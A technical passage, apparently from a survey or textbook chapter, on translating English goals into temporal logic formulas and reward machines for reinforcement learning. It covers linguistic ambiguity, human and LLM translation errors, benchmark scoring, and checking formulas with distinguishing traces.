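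Words such as "every" and "a" cause a related problem. Aruta et al. (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, give the example "Every agent can prevent a breach". It could mean that all the agents can prevent the same breach, or that each agent can prevent some breach, possibly a different one. F G p and G F p differ in the same way. F G p requires a single moment such that p holds at every step from that moment on, while G F p requires only that each step have some moment at or after it when p holds, and this moment can differ from step to step.

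### What listeners add

People also infer more from a sentence than its words strictly mean. Linguists call the added meaning an implicature. *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2025) applies the idea to temporal logic. The standard test is whether a speaker can cancel the added meaning without contradiction. For example, "The cart went to the left end and returned to the centre" suggests an order of events, but the speaker can add "but not in that order". The order is therefore an implicature and not part of the meaning of "and".

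Logical "and" does not specify order. Let a mean that the cart is left of −1. The sentence translates literally to F a ∧ F p. On the Gymnasium cart, F p is already true at step 0, so a cart that goes left and never returns satisfies the formula. The intended formula is F(a ∧ F p), which requires the cart to return after it goes left.

Gordon also discusses habitual sentences, which describe something that happens regularly. "The door will open when you approach" can describe one visit or every visit. In LTL, the second reading needs a G at the front of the formula. Without it, *approach* → F *open* applies only at step 0, so a door that stays shut for everyone who arrives later can still satisfy it.

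"Until" also carries an implicature. *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), contrasts two sentences about a robot. In "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full", nobody expects the robot to leave the moment the battery is full. In "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", most people expect the motor to switch off on arrival. The formula *on* U *arrived* allows the motor to keep running after arrival. A designer who wants it off has to write *on* U (*arrived* ∧ ¬*on*).

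### "If", "when" and "while"

Conditional sentences are common in requirements. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021) measured how much people disagree about them by showing 12 conditional sentences to 104 people who work with software requirements. Four sentences came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door, four came from NASA and European Space Agency documents, and four were abstract, in the style of "if event A, then event B". For each sentence, participants said what happens if the condition does not occur and when the consequence occurs.

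The first question split respondents almost evenly. In 51% of the 1,248 answers, they judged that the sentence leaves open what happens without the condition, and in 46.9% that the consequence does not occur without it. The remaining 2.1% were an option the researchers had included to catch careless reading. Familiarity with the subject did not produce agreement, since answers about the car door split 45% to 54.3%.

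The answers about timing varied more. We can see what they would mean for the cart from the sentence "if the cart leaves the centre, the warning light comes on", where w stands for the light.

| When the consequence occurs | Share of all answers | Formula for the warning light |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the condition | 29.8% | G(¬p → w) |
| Immediately afterwards | 20.1% | G(¬p → X w) |
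| At some indefinite later point | 37.1% | G(¬p → F w) |
| Timing is irrelevant | 13.0% | no temporal reading |

Participants largely agreed that "while" means at the same time, but they were divided over whether "after" means immediately or at some later point. They disagreed most about "if" and "when". For one "when" sentence, 34 people chose the same time, 43 immediately afterwards and 19 some later point. These figures may not carry over to other groups, because about 94% of participants worked in Germany and about 94% were not native English speakers. The paper argues that such people write and read many requirements anyway.

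The paper itself contains an example of how hard it is to get the formulas right. For readers who think the consequence cannot occur without the condition, it adds a formula, which for the warning light would be G(¬p̄ → ¬F w), where p̄ means that the cart is outside. Under this formula, whenever the cart is inside, the light must stay off from then on. The cart starts inside, so the light can never come on. Combined with any of the three formulas in the table, this means that the cart can never leave the centre. If the light is supposed to be on only while the cart is outside, G(w → ¬p) is enough.

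Restricted languages such as FRET's avoid some of this ambiguity by giving each word a fixed meaning. "Whenever" applies at every step where the condition is true, and "upon" applies only when it becomes true. A light that flashes once as the cart leaves satisfies the "upon" version of the warning rule but violates the "whenever" version. The writer still has to know the convention, because the everyday meanings of the two words overlap.

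### Mistakes about the logic

People sometimes write the wrong formula even when the English sentence is clear. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied this over two years in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). In the first round, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which the researchers used to build a test. In later rounds, they gave versions of the test to 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. The questions were about three coloured lights or the engine, door and headlight of a locomotive.

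The 2024 surveys by Greenman and colleagues added finite traces and complete beginners. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in both studies.

| Group | Logic | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | LTL | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | LTL | 24% | 47% |
| 31 beginners, before any lecture, 2022 | LTL | 48% | 66% |
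| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture, 2022 | LTL | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 | LTL and LTLf | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues, 2023 | LTL and LTLf | 20% | 34% |

The questions varied between groups, so the rows are not a ranking. In every row, though, writing a formula went worse than reading one. This is a problem for reward design, which requires someone to write the formula first.

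In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was a missing "always". For "whenever the Red light is on, it is off in the next state", people left out the G, so their formula applied only at the first state. Others put a condition at the wrong step, for example by writing x ∧ y when they meant "x and then y", which is x ∧ X y. Some added an operator that made the formula far too strict. G *red* U ¬*red* looks like "always red until not red", but the G requires a light that starts on to stay on forever, so the formula holds only if the light is off at the first step.

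Students misunderstood "until" in two ways. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud treated p U q as true even if q never happens. Someone who believes this might write u U a for "keep the pole up until the cart reaches the left end" and be surprised that a cart that keeps the pole balanced at the centre forever violates the formula. Others believed that p has to become false when q becomes true, which mistakes the implicature of the motor sentence for a rule of the logic.

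A few participants misread F G p itself, thinking that F G *red* is true only if the light stays on from the first time it comes on. Greenman and colleagues call this an "eager" F and found it in formulas written by students and formal methods researchers, who wrote F(*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*) for "the Red light is on in exactly one state". That formula allows the light to flash any number of times before its last flash. For the cart, the eager meaning is ¬p U G p, which means the cart stays outside the band until it enters for good. Since the Gymnasium cart starts inside the band, this becomes G p, and a single early wobble past 0.5 would count as failure.

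The finite-trace surveys found errors that come from confusing finite and infinite traces. Six answers used F G *green* as an infinite-trace formula for "green is on in the final state". This is correct on a finite trace, but an infinite trace has no final state. Beginners also tended to think that X X *red* requires red in all of the first three states, when it constrains only the third.

An ambiguous sentence and a mistake about the logic can produce the same wrong formula, but they call for different remedies. Suppose one person translates the cart goal as F[0,250] G[0,100] p and another translates it as G[250,500] p. Both may understand their formulas perfectly and disagree about what the person who stated the goal wanted, in which case someone has to ask. If a third person writes G F p and believes that it keeps the cart in the band, asking won't help, because the third person already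 understands the goal. It would help to show them an example of a cart that keeps swinging out of the band and still satisfies the formula.

Greenman and colleagues tried to keep the two apart. They gave a separate label to formulas that were correct for an unintended but reasonable reading. "Blue will turn on", for instance, was supposed to mean F *blue*, but some students required the light to be off first. The 57 students gave 18 answers of this kind. After the researchers reworded the questions, the 29 researchers gave one and the last 11 students gave none. Those 11 students still got 47% of the formulas wrong, the same rate as the earlier class, so clearer English did not remove the mistakes about the logic. (With only 11 students, the match between the rates may be a coincidence.)

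Gordon reanalysed the wrong formulas from the last two rounds and argues that language explains more of them than this suggests. An implicature or a habitual reading could account for 12 of the experts' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. In eight of those expert mistakes and ten of those student mistakes, the person formalized a habit as a single occasion, usually by leaving out G. In 23 of the 24 cases, the formula left out implied meaning, and in the other it added too much. One expert, formalizing a light that is on exactly once, wrote ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ G ¬*red*), which requires the light to be on and off in the same state. The formula would be right if "∧" meant "and then", as "and" often does in English.

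This is suggestive, but Gordon labelled all the errors alone and applied a label whenever a linguistic explanation fitted even part of a mistake. The data cannot show what participants were thinking, and some errors may have been slips. An error can also have a linguistic cause even when the sentence is unambiguous. "Whenever the Red light is on" clearly refers to every occasion, and a person who omits the G has probably understood the English and expected the logic to work the same way.

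The distinction also affects how researchers score automatic translators. A benchmark with one reference formula per sentence counts a reasonable alternative reading as an error, just like a misplaced operator. *LTLGuard* (2026) therefore scores each translation twice, once against a single expert reading and once against any plausible reading. Many of the translations marked wrong by the first score are plausible alternative readings.

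## Translating the sentence with a language model

Most recent systems for translating English into temporal logic use a language model. Older ones matched sentences against hand-written templates or accepted only restricted English, as FRET does. A language model accepts any sentence, but when a sentence has several defensible translations, the model usually returns a single formula without listing the others.

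### Five steps from sentence to formula

Some systems take these steps one at a time and others generate the whole formula at once, but all must make the same decisions.

1. Find the predicates. In "eventually the cart stays near the centre", the only part that is true or false of a single state is "the cart is near the centre". "Eventually" and "stays" are about time, so they wait until step 4.
2. Tie each predicate to a state variable and a threshold. The translator has to pick x from the four state numbers, know that the centre is at 0, and supply the width of the band. The result is |x| < 0.5.
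3. Replace each predicate with a symbol. The sentence becomes "eventually p stays true", which has the same form whether p is about a cart or a boiler.
4. Choose the operators and intervals. "Stays" gives G p, and "eventually" puts an F in front, so the formula is F G p. If the person also asked for a two-second hold that begins within five seconds, the translator divides both times by 0.02 and writes F[0,250] G[0,100] p.
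5. Check the syntax. A parser confirms that the brackets close and that every operator has what it needs, such as a formula on each side of U.

Step 1 goes wrong when the translator turns too large a phrase into one symbol. "Near the centre with the pole up" contains two predicates. If the translator uses one symbol for both, the formula can't require the pole to be up from the start and the cart to be near the centre only later. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in several models. Given "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute", they used one symbol for the whole sentence instead of writing ¬p ∧ ¬q.

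Step 4 causes the most trouble, and step 5 doesn't catch its errors because F p, G F p, F G p and G p are all valid syntax. A model that swaps the operators in F G p writes G F p, which the swinging cart satisfies. A model can also drop the requirement that p stay true. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RESTL* from LLaMA 3-8B, a small open model that they had trained further on this task. The model was given a sentence saying that a signal "remains" below 0.3 from 1 to 3 time units later, and it wrote F[1,3] instead of G[1,3]. The same mistake with the cart gives F[0,250] F[0,100] p. Nested "eventually" windows add up, so this is equivalent to F[0,350] p, which every Gymnasium episode satisfies at step 0.

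Danso and colleagues also found models writing F for G and G for F, but they do not count how often G F replaced F G. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, in which models checked whether a trace satisfies a formula. The models were reliable on formulas with a single operator, such as F p or G p, and their errors were concentrated in formulas that repeat X or nest F and G together.

### How to score a translation

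Researchers usually score a translator by comparing its formula with a reference formula that somebody has written for the same sentence. Exact match gives a point only if the two are the same. Text-overlap measures give partial credit. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both formulas in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has length L, the balanced version of the score is

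$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{\text{length of prediction} + \text{length of reference}}$$

By logical equivalence, the two formulas match if they are true on exactly the same traces, even if they are written differently. Here are the three measures for the cart, with F G p as the reference.

| Model's formula | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Logical relation to F G p |
|---|---|---|---|
| F G p | yes | 1.00 | equivalent |
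| true U G p | no | 0.57 | equivalent |
| G F p | no | 0.67 | weaker |
| F p | no | 0.80 | weaker |
| G p | no | 0.80 | stronger |

The second formula is the definition of F written out, so it means the same as the reference, yet it has the lowest overlap score in the table. F p has one of the highest scores among the wrong answers, although a cart can satisfy it by passing through the centre once and never returning.

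To test equivalence, a program checks two implications, one in each direction. Danso and colleagues use the model checker NuSMV, which searches for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If the language model wrote G F p, the search would find a trace in which the cart goes in and out of the band forever. Knowing which implication failed matters for reward design. A formula that is too strong rejects good behaviour, and training will probably fail visibly, whereas one that is too weak lets the agent earn full reward for something the person didn't want.

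Checking equivalence also has limitations. The two formulas must use the same symbols, so the checker cannot compare a formula that uses *rpm* with one that uses *rotational_speed*. The result also depends on whether traces are finite or infinite. NuSMV interprets LTL over infinite traces, where F G p and G F p differ, but on a finite episode both test only whether p holds at the last step, so an LTLf checker would correctly treat them as equivalent. And with only one reference formula, any other reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence still counts as an error.

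### Training a translator

DeepSTL (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) avoided the shortage of examples by generating them. A program sampled formulas from templates, a grammar produced English for each one, and a neural network learned from the pairs. The grammar produced regular English, so the training pairs contained little of the variety in how people write. NL2TL (2023) used a large language model to produce the training pairs, then fine-tuned a smaller existing model, T5, by training it further on those pairs. Lang2LTL, from the same year, translated commands for robots into LTL formulas whose symbols a planner could use.

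Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce reference formulas, and it gives no separate signal about which part of a formula is wrong. RESTL tries to supply one with reinforcement learning, so here the translator is itself an agent and its action is to write a formula. Fang and colleagues score each formula in four ways:

- the share of the reference's predicates that it contains;
- how similar it is to the original sentence once a language model has turned it back into English;
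- how close its length is to the reference's length;
- its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference.

They train a separate reward model for each score instead of using the scores directly as rewards. To do this, they have the translator generate several formulas for a sentence, pair a higher-scoring formula with a lower-scoring one, and train the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring one, starting with easy examples. They then train the translator on a weighted sum of the four reward models' outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

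Three of the four scores would do little to stop the swap in the cart formula. The swapped formula, G F p, gets full marks for predicate and length, and its overlap score is 0.67. The fourth score compares the English versions, "always eventually near" and "eventually always near", which a similarity measure could easily rate as close. Length also has the largest weight in the sum, 0.35, although removing it reduces accuracy the least.

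The tests used two datasets, each with 14,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. The strongest earlier system was KGST, in which a fine-tuned LLaMA drafts a formula and GPT-4 revises it using similar examples.

| Formula accuracy | DeepSTL dataset | STL-DivEn dataset |
|---|---|---|
| RESTL | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| KGST | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| LLaMA 3-8B, fine-tuned only | 28.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.6% | 47.3% |
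| DeepSTL | 20.0% | 19.9% |

These percentages probably give credit token by token rather than counting only fully correct formulas. The paper describes formula accuracy as exact matching at the level of tokens, and it also reports template accuracy, which compares only structure. On STL-DivEn, DeepSTL has a formula accuracy of 19.9% and a template accuracy of 18.8%. A formula that matches completely must also match in structure, so formula accuracy could not be higher than template accuracy if it counted whole formulas.

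The paper's error count is easier to interpret. Among 100 formulas from each system, there were 39 operator errors for the fine-tuned LLaMA, 27 for KGST and 15 for RESTL. Five annotators who did not know which system wrote each formula preferred RESTL to KGST in 58.7% of comparisons on STL-DivEn, with 25.4% ties. So the extra rewards seem to help with operators, even though none of them tests logical meaning.

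### Tools and rewards for single steps

Many requirements also need arithmetic, which language models sometimes get wrong. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes it to ordinary programs. Its translator, a 4-billion-parameter open model that runs on a company's own machines, can call four tools, which convert durations to seconds, convert units, evaluate expressions, and compute the time between two moments. For a requirement about exceeding 10,000 feet and reaching 200 knots within half an hour, the tools return 3048 metres, 102.89 metres per second and 1800 seconds, and the model puts these into the formula. It writes the formula as a tree, with each operator above the parts it applies to, so misplaced brackets cannot change the meaning.

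Training rewards the steps as well as the result. A checker gives step k a score c_k of 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the final formula matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The reward for step k is

$$R_k = \Big(\prod_{\ell<k} c_\ell\Big)\; c_k\; \Big(C + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-C)\Big)$$

Suppose the sentence says that the cart must begin a two-second hold "within five seconds". The model calls one tool to get 5 seconds and another to compute 5 / 0.02 = 250 steps. If the final formula is correct, each call earns 1. If the model instead writes G F for F G, each call earns 0.5, because the arithmetic is correct but the final formula is wrong. If the first call is invalid, both calls earn 0, even if the second is correct.

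The final formula has a separate reward. A program compares its tree with the reference formula's tree from the top down and gives no credit for a wrong operator or anything beneath it. An imperfect match scores at most 0.3. A formula with F and G swapped is wrong at the top, so it scores zero, whereas ROUGE-L would have given it most of the full score.

Ye and colleagues also built a dataset, STL-Bench, with 28,880 pairs in English and Chinese from six engineering fields. About 73% of the pairs need some calculation. They scored translators by whether the trees matched exactly, ignoring the order of parts joined by "and" or "or" and allowing small numerical differences. They also had people judge the meaning of 100 sampled cases in each language, and they wrote about 200 further requirements by hand.

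| System | English, exact match | English, human check | Chinese, exact match | Chinese, human check | Hand-written set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 47% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 27% | 49% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 27% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | – | 19% | – | – |

ReasonSTL is almost twice as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 in English when scored by exact match, but the two are level when judged by humans. Most of the lead therefore came from writing formulas in the form the dataset uses, which the model learns by training on that dataset. It is still impressive that such a small model can match Claude Opus 4.7 in human judgement. Without the training, it scored 7% in English. Imitating reference answers raised this to 20%, reinforcement learning without tools reached 42%, and the tools and step rewards added the last nine points.

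Of 75 wrong answers from GPT-5.4, 30 included an event operator that the reference lacked, typically *rise*, which is true only at the moment a condition becomes true. For a sentence beginning "If the current surges past 75 amperes", GPT-5.4's formula applied only when the current rose above 75, while the reference applied whenever it was above 75. The paper counts this as an error, but many readers would take "surges past" to mean crossing the threshold, so the formula may be a second reasonable reading. Another 26 answers had problems with signal names, including harmless differences such as *rotational_speed* for *rpm*.

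Some references are wrong. One requirement is that a robot's tool stay within 5 cm of a target point, but the reference allows only 5 mm in each direction, so exact match penalizes a correct translation.

ReasonSTL makes a version of the missing "always" mistake that is common among people. In one example, an antenna's pitch had to stay under 1.2 degrees throughout a 120-second manoeuvre, and if it exceeded 0.8 degrees, it had to fall below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The model put the second condition outside the "always", so it applied only at time 0. The same mistake would give a rule that the cart must come back whenever it leaves the centre no effect, because every episode starts in the centre.

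On the older DeepSTL dataset, a version of ReasonSTL without tools scored 81.4%, against 66.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.9% for RESTL. The comparison with RESTL is unreliable because its figure comes from its own paper and seems to be scored by token, while the other two are scored by whole formula.

### The Stony Brook tests

Danso and colleagues at Stony Brook University published the most thorough of these evaluations in April 2026, judging translations by logical equivalence. They tested seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tasks. The newest model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main translation task used 306 sentences from *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues' study of human mistakes, and 141 from textbooks. The models received the symbols along with each sentence, so they could skip steps 1 to 3.

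Each model received up to three kinds of prompt. The minimal prompt listed the operators. The detailed one added a grammar and definitions. The Python one presented the task as unfinished code for the model to complete with a formula built from pieces such as Eventually(...) and Always(...). The researchers also varied the help, giving the model no examples, three examples, or one chance to revise its own answer.

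| Task | Test items | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the predicates in a sentence | 144 | 81% (F1 score) |
| Say whether a formula is well formed | 299 | 84% |
| Translate a sentence into LTL | 447 | 64% or 72% |
| Say whether a trace satisfies a formula | 306 formulas | 100% |
| Write a satisfying and a violating trace | 306 formulas | 75% |
| Translate into LTL about the past | 294 | 73% |

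Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the 100% with the Python prompt, and no other model scored above 81% on that task. The models were surprisingly bad at judging syntax. With the detailed prompt, they rejected on average half of the valid formulas, including one formula rejected because its symbol had a made-up name, *wykepokyro*, and accepted about 15% of the malformed ones. An ordinary parser makes neither mistake, so there is no reason to use a language model for step 5.

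The paper gives the best translation result as 63.6% in its full results but 72.1% in its summary. It also reports that only 24.4% of all translations were equivalent to the reference, but this average is even harder to interpret because the counts behind it look odd. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the detailed prompt and three examples, the paper lists 235 equivalent formulas, 182 that were not equivalent, and 458 that NuSMV could not compare, which makes 875 results for 447 sentences. The paper says it leaves incomparable formulas out of its accuracy figures. Claude would then score 56%, but the accuracy column lists 28%. The low average is probably due as much to formatting and bookkeeping as to the difficulty of temporal logic.

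The paper's main finding, that the Python prompt improves translation substantially, also needs a qualification because the averages it compares come from different sets of models. The average was 46% with Python and 32% with each of the other prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two strongest models in the Python results, did this task only with the Python prompt, and the OpenAI models did it only with the others. Of the two models tested with all three prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from about 21% with the minimal prompt to 33% with Python, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 24%.

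The Python prompt has a further problem for goals like the cart's. It includes a small program that defines what each operator means, and that program works on finite lists of states. Under its rules F G p and G F p are the same formula. NuSMV then marks the answer over infinite traces, where they differ. A model that followed the prompt exactly could write either one and lose the point. (The detailed prompt is not perfect either. It forbids operators about the past and then lists four of them as allowed.)

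In a smaller test, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, on 56 of the *Little Tricky Logic* sentences and 56 security requirements, such as rules about when users must log in again. Here they also tried withholding the symbols, so that the model had to find the predicates itself. The table gives the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference.

| Help given | Little Tricky Logic, with symbols | Without symbols | Security, with symbols | Without symbols |
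|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 48% | 53% | 47% |
| Three examples | 54% | 48% | 38% | 44% |
| Self-revision | 51% | 49% | 59% | 40% |

The paper concludes that security requirements are somewhat harder and that finding the right predicates matters more for them. The evidence is weak because there are so few sentences, and when the model was given the symbols, it did better on security in two of the three rows. Supplying the symbols made little difference on the *Little Tricky Logic* sentences, which suggests that step 4 was the main obstacle there.

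The direction of the errors is more useful for reward design, because an agent can exploit a formula that is too weak. When the symbols were supplied but no other help was given, the percentages for *Little Tricky Logic* correspond to 54 comparable formulas. Of these, 25 were equivalent to the reference, 14 were weaker, 4 were stronger, and 11 were neither. The main experiment shows the same tendency, with 34.5% of predictions implied by the reference and 31.5% implying it. The paper calls this a tendency to over-specify, but by its own definitions it is a tendency to under-specify, since a formula that the reference implies accepts every trace the reference accepts, and possibly more.

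Current models may score higher than this, since the main Stony Brook tests used models from 2025 and earlier, and the ReasonSTL tests used models from May 2026 or before. The training data for all of these models may have included the public test sentences. Many of those sentences are also harder than the cart goal, which has one predicate and two operators. The tests do show that a formula can be well formed and contain the right predicates but still mean the wrong thing. These models usually failed this way.

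### Writing the reward machine directly

A language model can also write the reward machine directly, without a formula. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description of a task and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o wrote the automaton and the Python code that detects each event, along with a short English instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticized the draft over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct it. The agent then trained with the current stage's instruction as part of its input, which helped it reuse what it had learned when the same stage appeared in another task.

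This worked well on tasks with a long series of subgoals. In three grid-world puzzles involving keys, doors and obstacles, the agent came close to the maximum reward, while every baseline failed to learn. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond; an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. These results show that the machines were good enough to train on, but not how often a generated machine matches its description. To estimate that, the researchers had open models write machines for 1,000 tasks and asked another language model to judge them. Larger models did better, but the judging model can misread a description in the same way as the model that wrote the machine.

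*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) used a stricter test. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, wrote ten machines for each of 12 tasks, and the researchers checked whether each machine treated every trace the same way as one written by an expert. Of the 120 machines, 114 did, and the other six were malformed. When the model received the expert's predicates, all 120 were right.

That is far better than any of the LTL scores, but the tasks were easier to translate. "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle" gives the order of events, and none of the 12 tasks has a deadline, a numerical threshold or the word "stay". "Open both the drawer and the window" is finished the first time both are open. A machine for the cart that finished the first time p held would reward F p.

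The harder part of *RM-VLM* was step 2. The agent saw only images, so a model that reads images had to decide whether each predicate was true. In a simple grid world, its answers were 99.6% accurate. In a simulated robot scene, it was right about whether the window was fully open only 59% of the time. The window was fully open in 36% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. The method reduces the effect of these errors by keeping a probability for each stage of the task instead of committing to one. Even so, on the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, the agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% when it had the true labels. All the agents trained on machines written by experts, so Parac and Ardon tested the translation and the training separately but did not test the whole process from sentence to policy.

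Without a formula, a person can still inspect the automaton, and Creus Castanver and colleagues found theirs easy to read and modify. But the meaning is now spread over the transitions, the reward numbers and the code that detects events. F G p fits on one line and is easy to compare with G F p. In a reward machine, the same difference may depend on which transition gives the reward. Suppose a model writes a machine for the cart with two states, inside and outside, and a reward of 1 for each move from outside to inside. This rewards the cart for reaching the centre but not for staying there, a flaw that is easy to miss. A cart that starts in the centre and stays there for the whole episode receives 0, while the cart that swings between −0.8 and 0.8 every four seconds enters the band five times in ten seconds and receives 5.

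## Checking the formula before training

Training on a wrong formula can run for hours and still end with a high return, so checking the formula first is worthwhile. A computer can find some mistakes, but finding the others takes time from the person who set the goal, because only they know what they meant.

### Can the formula be true, and can it be false?

A formula is unsatisfiable if no trace makes it true and trivial if every trace does. The agent can learn nothing from either kind, since every policy fails under the first and succeeds under the second. One program can check for both, because φ is trivial exactly when ¬φ is unsatisfiable. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) describes a test set for translators built from random LTL formulas, with unsatisfiable, trivial, and duplicate formulas removed.

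The checker needs the definitions of the symbols. For example, "the cart goes to the left end and then returns to the centre" should be F(a ∧ F p), where x is the cart's position, a means x < −1, and p means |x| < 0.5. A translator that drops the inner F writes F(a ∧ p), which requires the cart to be in both places at the same moment. The checker can use these definitions to reject the formula as impossible, but it would accept the formula if it treated a and p as unrelated symbols.

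The checker also needs the starting conditions of an episode. F p is not trivial in general, but every episode of the Gymnasium cart satisfies it because the cart starts inside the band. The checker detects this by searching for a trace that satisfies p ∧ ¬F p, meaning that the cart starts inside the band and is never inside it. No such trace exists, so F p is trivial for this cart. The same test shows that F[0,250] F[0,100] p is trivial too.

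The rules of the environment can also make two different formulas accept the same runs. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) give an example from a simulated taxi. The taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up, so "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver the passenger" are equivalent there.

A recent paper shows how easily a contradiction gets into print. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, train agents on five systems, including the cart with its position x rescaled. The cart has to go past 3 and later past −3, without ever reaching 6 or −6. After each visit to a target, it also has to return to the region between −2 and 2 within 30 steps. The paper writes this last requirement as

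$$G\big((a_1 \vee a_2) \rightarrow F_{[0,30]}(b_1 \wedge b_2)\big)$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two targets, and b₁ and b₂ together should describe the central region. Each predicate is true when its function is zero or more. The printed functions for the central region are

$$\mu_{b_1} = x - 2, \qquad \mu_{b_2} = -(x + 2)$$

b₁ requires x to be at least 2, and b₂ requires x to be at most −2. No position meets both conditions, so b₁ ∧ b₂ is false at every step. The cart can never fulfil the "return" part, so it can satisfy the requirement only by visiting neither target. Another part of the task, F(a₁ ∧ F a₂), requires the cart to visit both, so the full formula is unsatisfiable. Reversing both signs, to 2 − x and x + 2, gives the intended region.

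The error is probably in the printed predicates and not in the code used for the experiments. Bozkurt and colleagues report that their agents satisfied the full task in nearly every test run, which is impossible for an unsatisfiable formula. They also give 1.5 as the largest possible robustness. That is correct for the intended region, since a cart at 4.5 is 1.5 past the edge of the target and 1.5 short of the unsafe zone.

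A cart that never visits a target satisfies the return requirement vacuously, so checking that requirement alone would have missed the mistake. An agent trained on it alone could earn full reward by staying away from both targets. To rule out vacuous satisfaction, the checker can add the condition that the trigger happens, here F(a₁ ∨ a₂), and test again. With the printed predicates, the combined formula is unsatisfiable.

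F G p and G F p both pass all of these tests. A computer can prove that the two formulas differ, but it cannot determine which one the person wants.

### Showing traces on which the formulas disagree

One way to find out is to show the person a behaviour that one formula accepts and the other rejects. F G p implies G F p, so any trace that separates them must satisfy G F p and violate F G p. This means the cart has to be inside the band infinitely often and outside it infinitely often. A single state repeated forever cannot do that, but two can:

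inside, outside, inside, outside, … without end

This is the shortest loop that separates the two formulas. If the person accepts it, F G p is wrong, and if the person rejects it, G F p is wrong. A step lasts only 0.02 seconds, so it would be better to show the cart that swings between −0.8 and 0.8, which follows the same pattern slowly enough to watch.

The person has to understand that the loop never ends, because on a finite trace both formulas test only the last step. Roy and Huang encountered this problem with a program that learns LTLf formulas. In one test, the correct formula was G F a, but the program returned F G a after a misleading hint. Under Roy and Huang's definitions, the two formulas differ only on the empty trace, which has no states for a person to judge.

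Formulas with time limits are easier to separate because an ordinary episode is enough. Suppose the cart stays inside for the first two seconds and is outside at second 8. This episode satisfies F[0,250] G[0,100] p and violates G[250,500] p, so the person's answer eliminates one of the two formulas.

With more than two candidates, somebody has to choose which traces to show. The method that Roy and Huang propose works as follows.

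1. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the traces labelled so far.
2. It takes one of the smallest as its current guess and compares it with a rival from the list.
3. It searches for a trace on which the two disagree. If there is none, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the teacher accepts or rejects the trace, and the program deletes every formula that gives the opposite verdict.

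The program was tested on 36 target formulas, including F G a and G F a. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more traces when it could show any sequence of events, and 2.5 more when it could show only what was possible in a given environment. Some searches generated as many as 5.1 million formulas. The program found a formula equivalent to the target in every run when it compared its guess with all the remaining rival formulas. When it compared only three at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question, success depended on the order of the rivals. In the worst case, it found the target in 64 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces and in 40 of 80 runs in environments.

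These tests used a program as the teacher instead of a person. It labeled traces by evaluating the target formula, so it never made a mistake. A person who mislabeled even one trace would permanently eliminate the correct formula. The tests also started with a limit on formula size that was only one above the target's size.

The tests also show why the traces need to be chosen carefully. Roy and Huang took the wrong formulas that the three-rival version had produced and checked them against random behaviour. Of 135 wrong formulas in the environments, 60 random runs exposed 3, and 300 exposed 21. The rest disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. These rare disagreements still matter for reward design, because a trained agent does not behave at random. It moves towards whatever earns reward, which may well be the rare behaviour on which the wrong formula and the right one disagree.

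### Trying this with people

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with users. Its tool, PICK, starts from a handful of candidate formulas, which would normally come from a language model. It shows two traces at a time, and the user accepts each one, rejects it or marks it as unsure. A candidate normally drops out after two votes against it, so one careless answer does not eliminate it. To win, a candidate also needs votes in its favour. If no candidate survives, either all the formulas were wrong or the user's answers were inconsistent.

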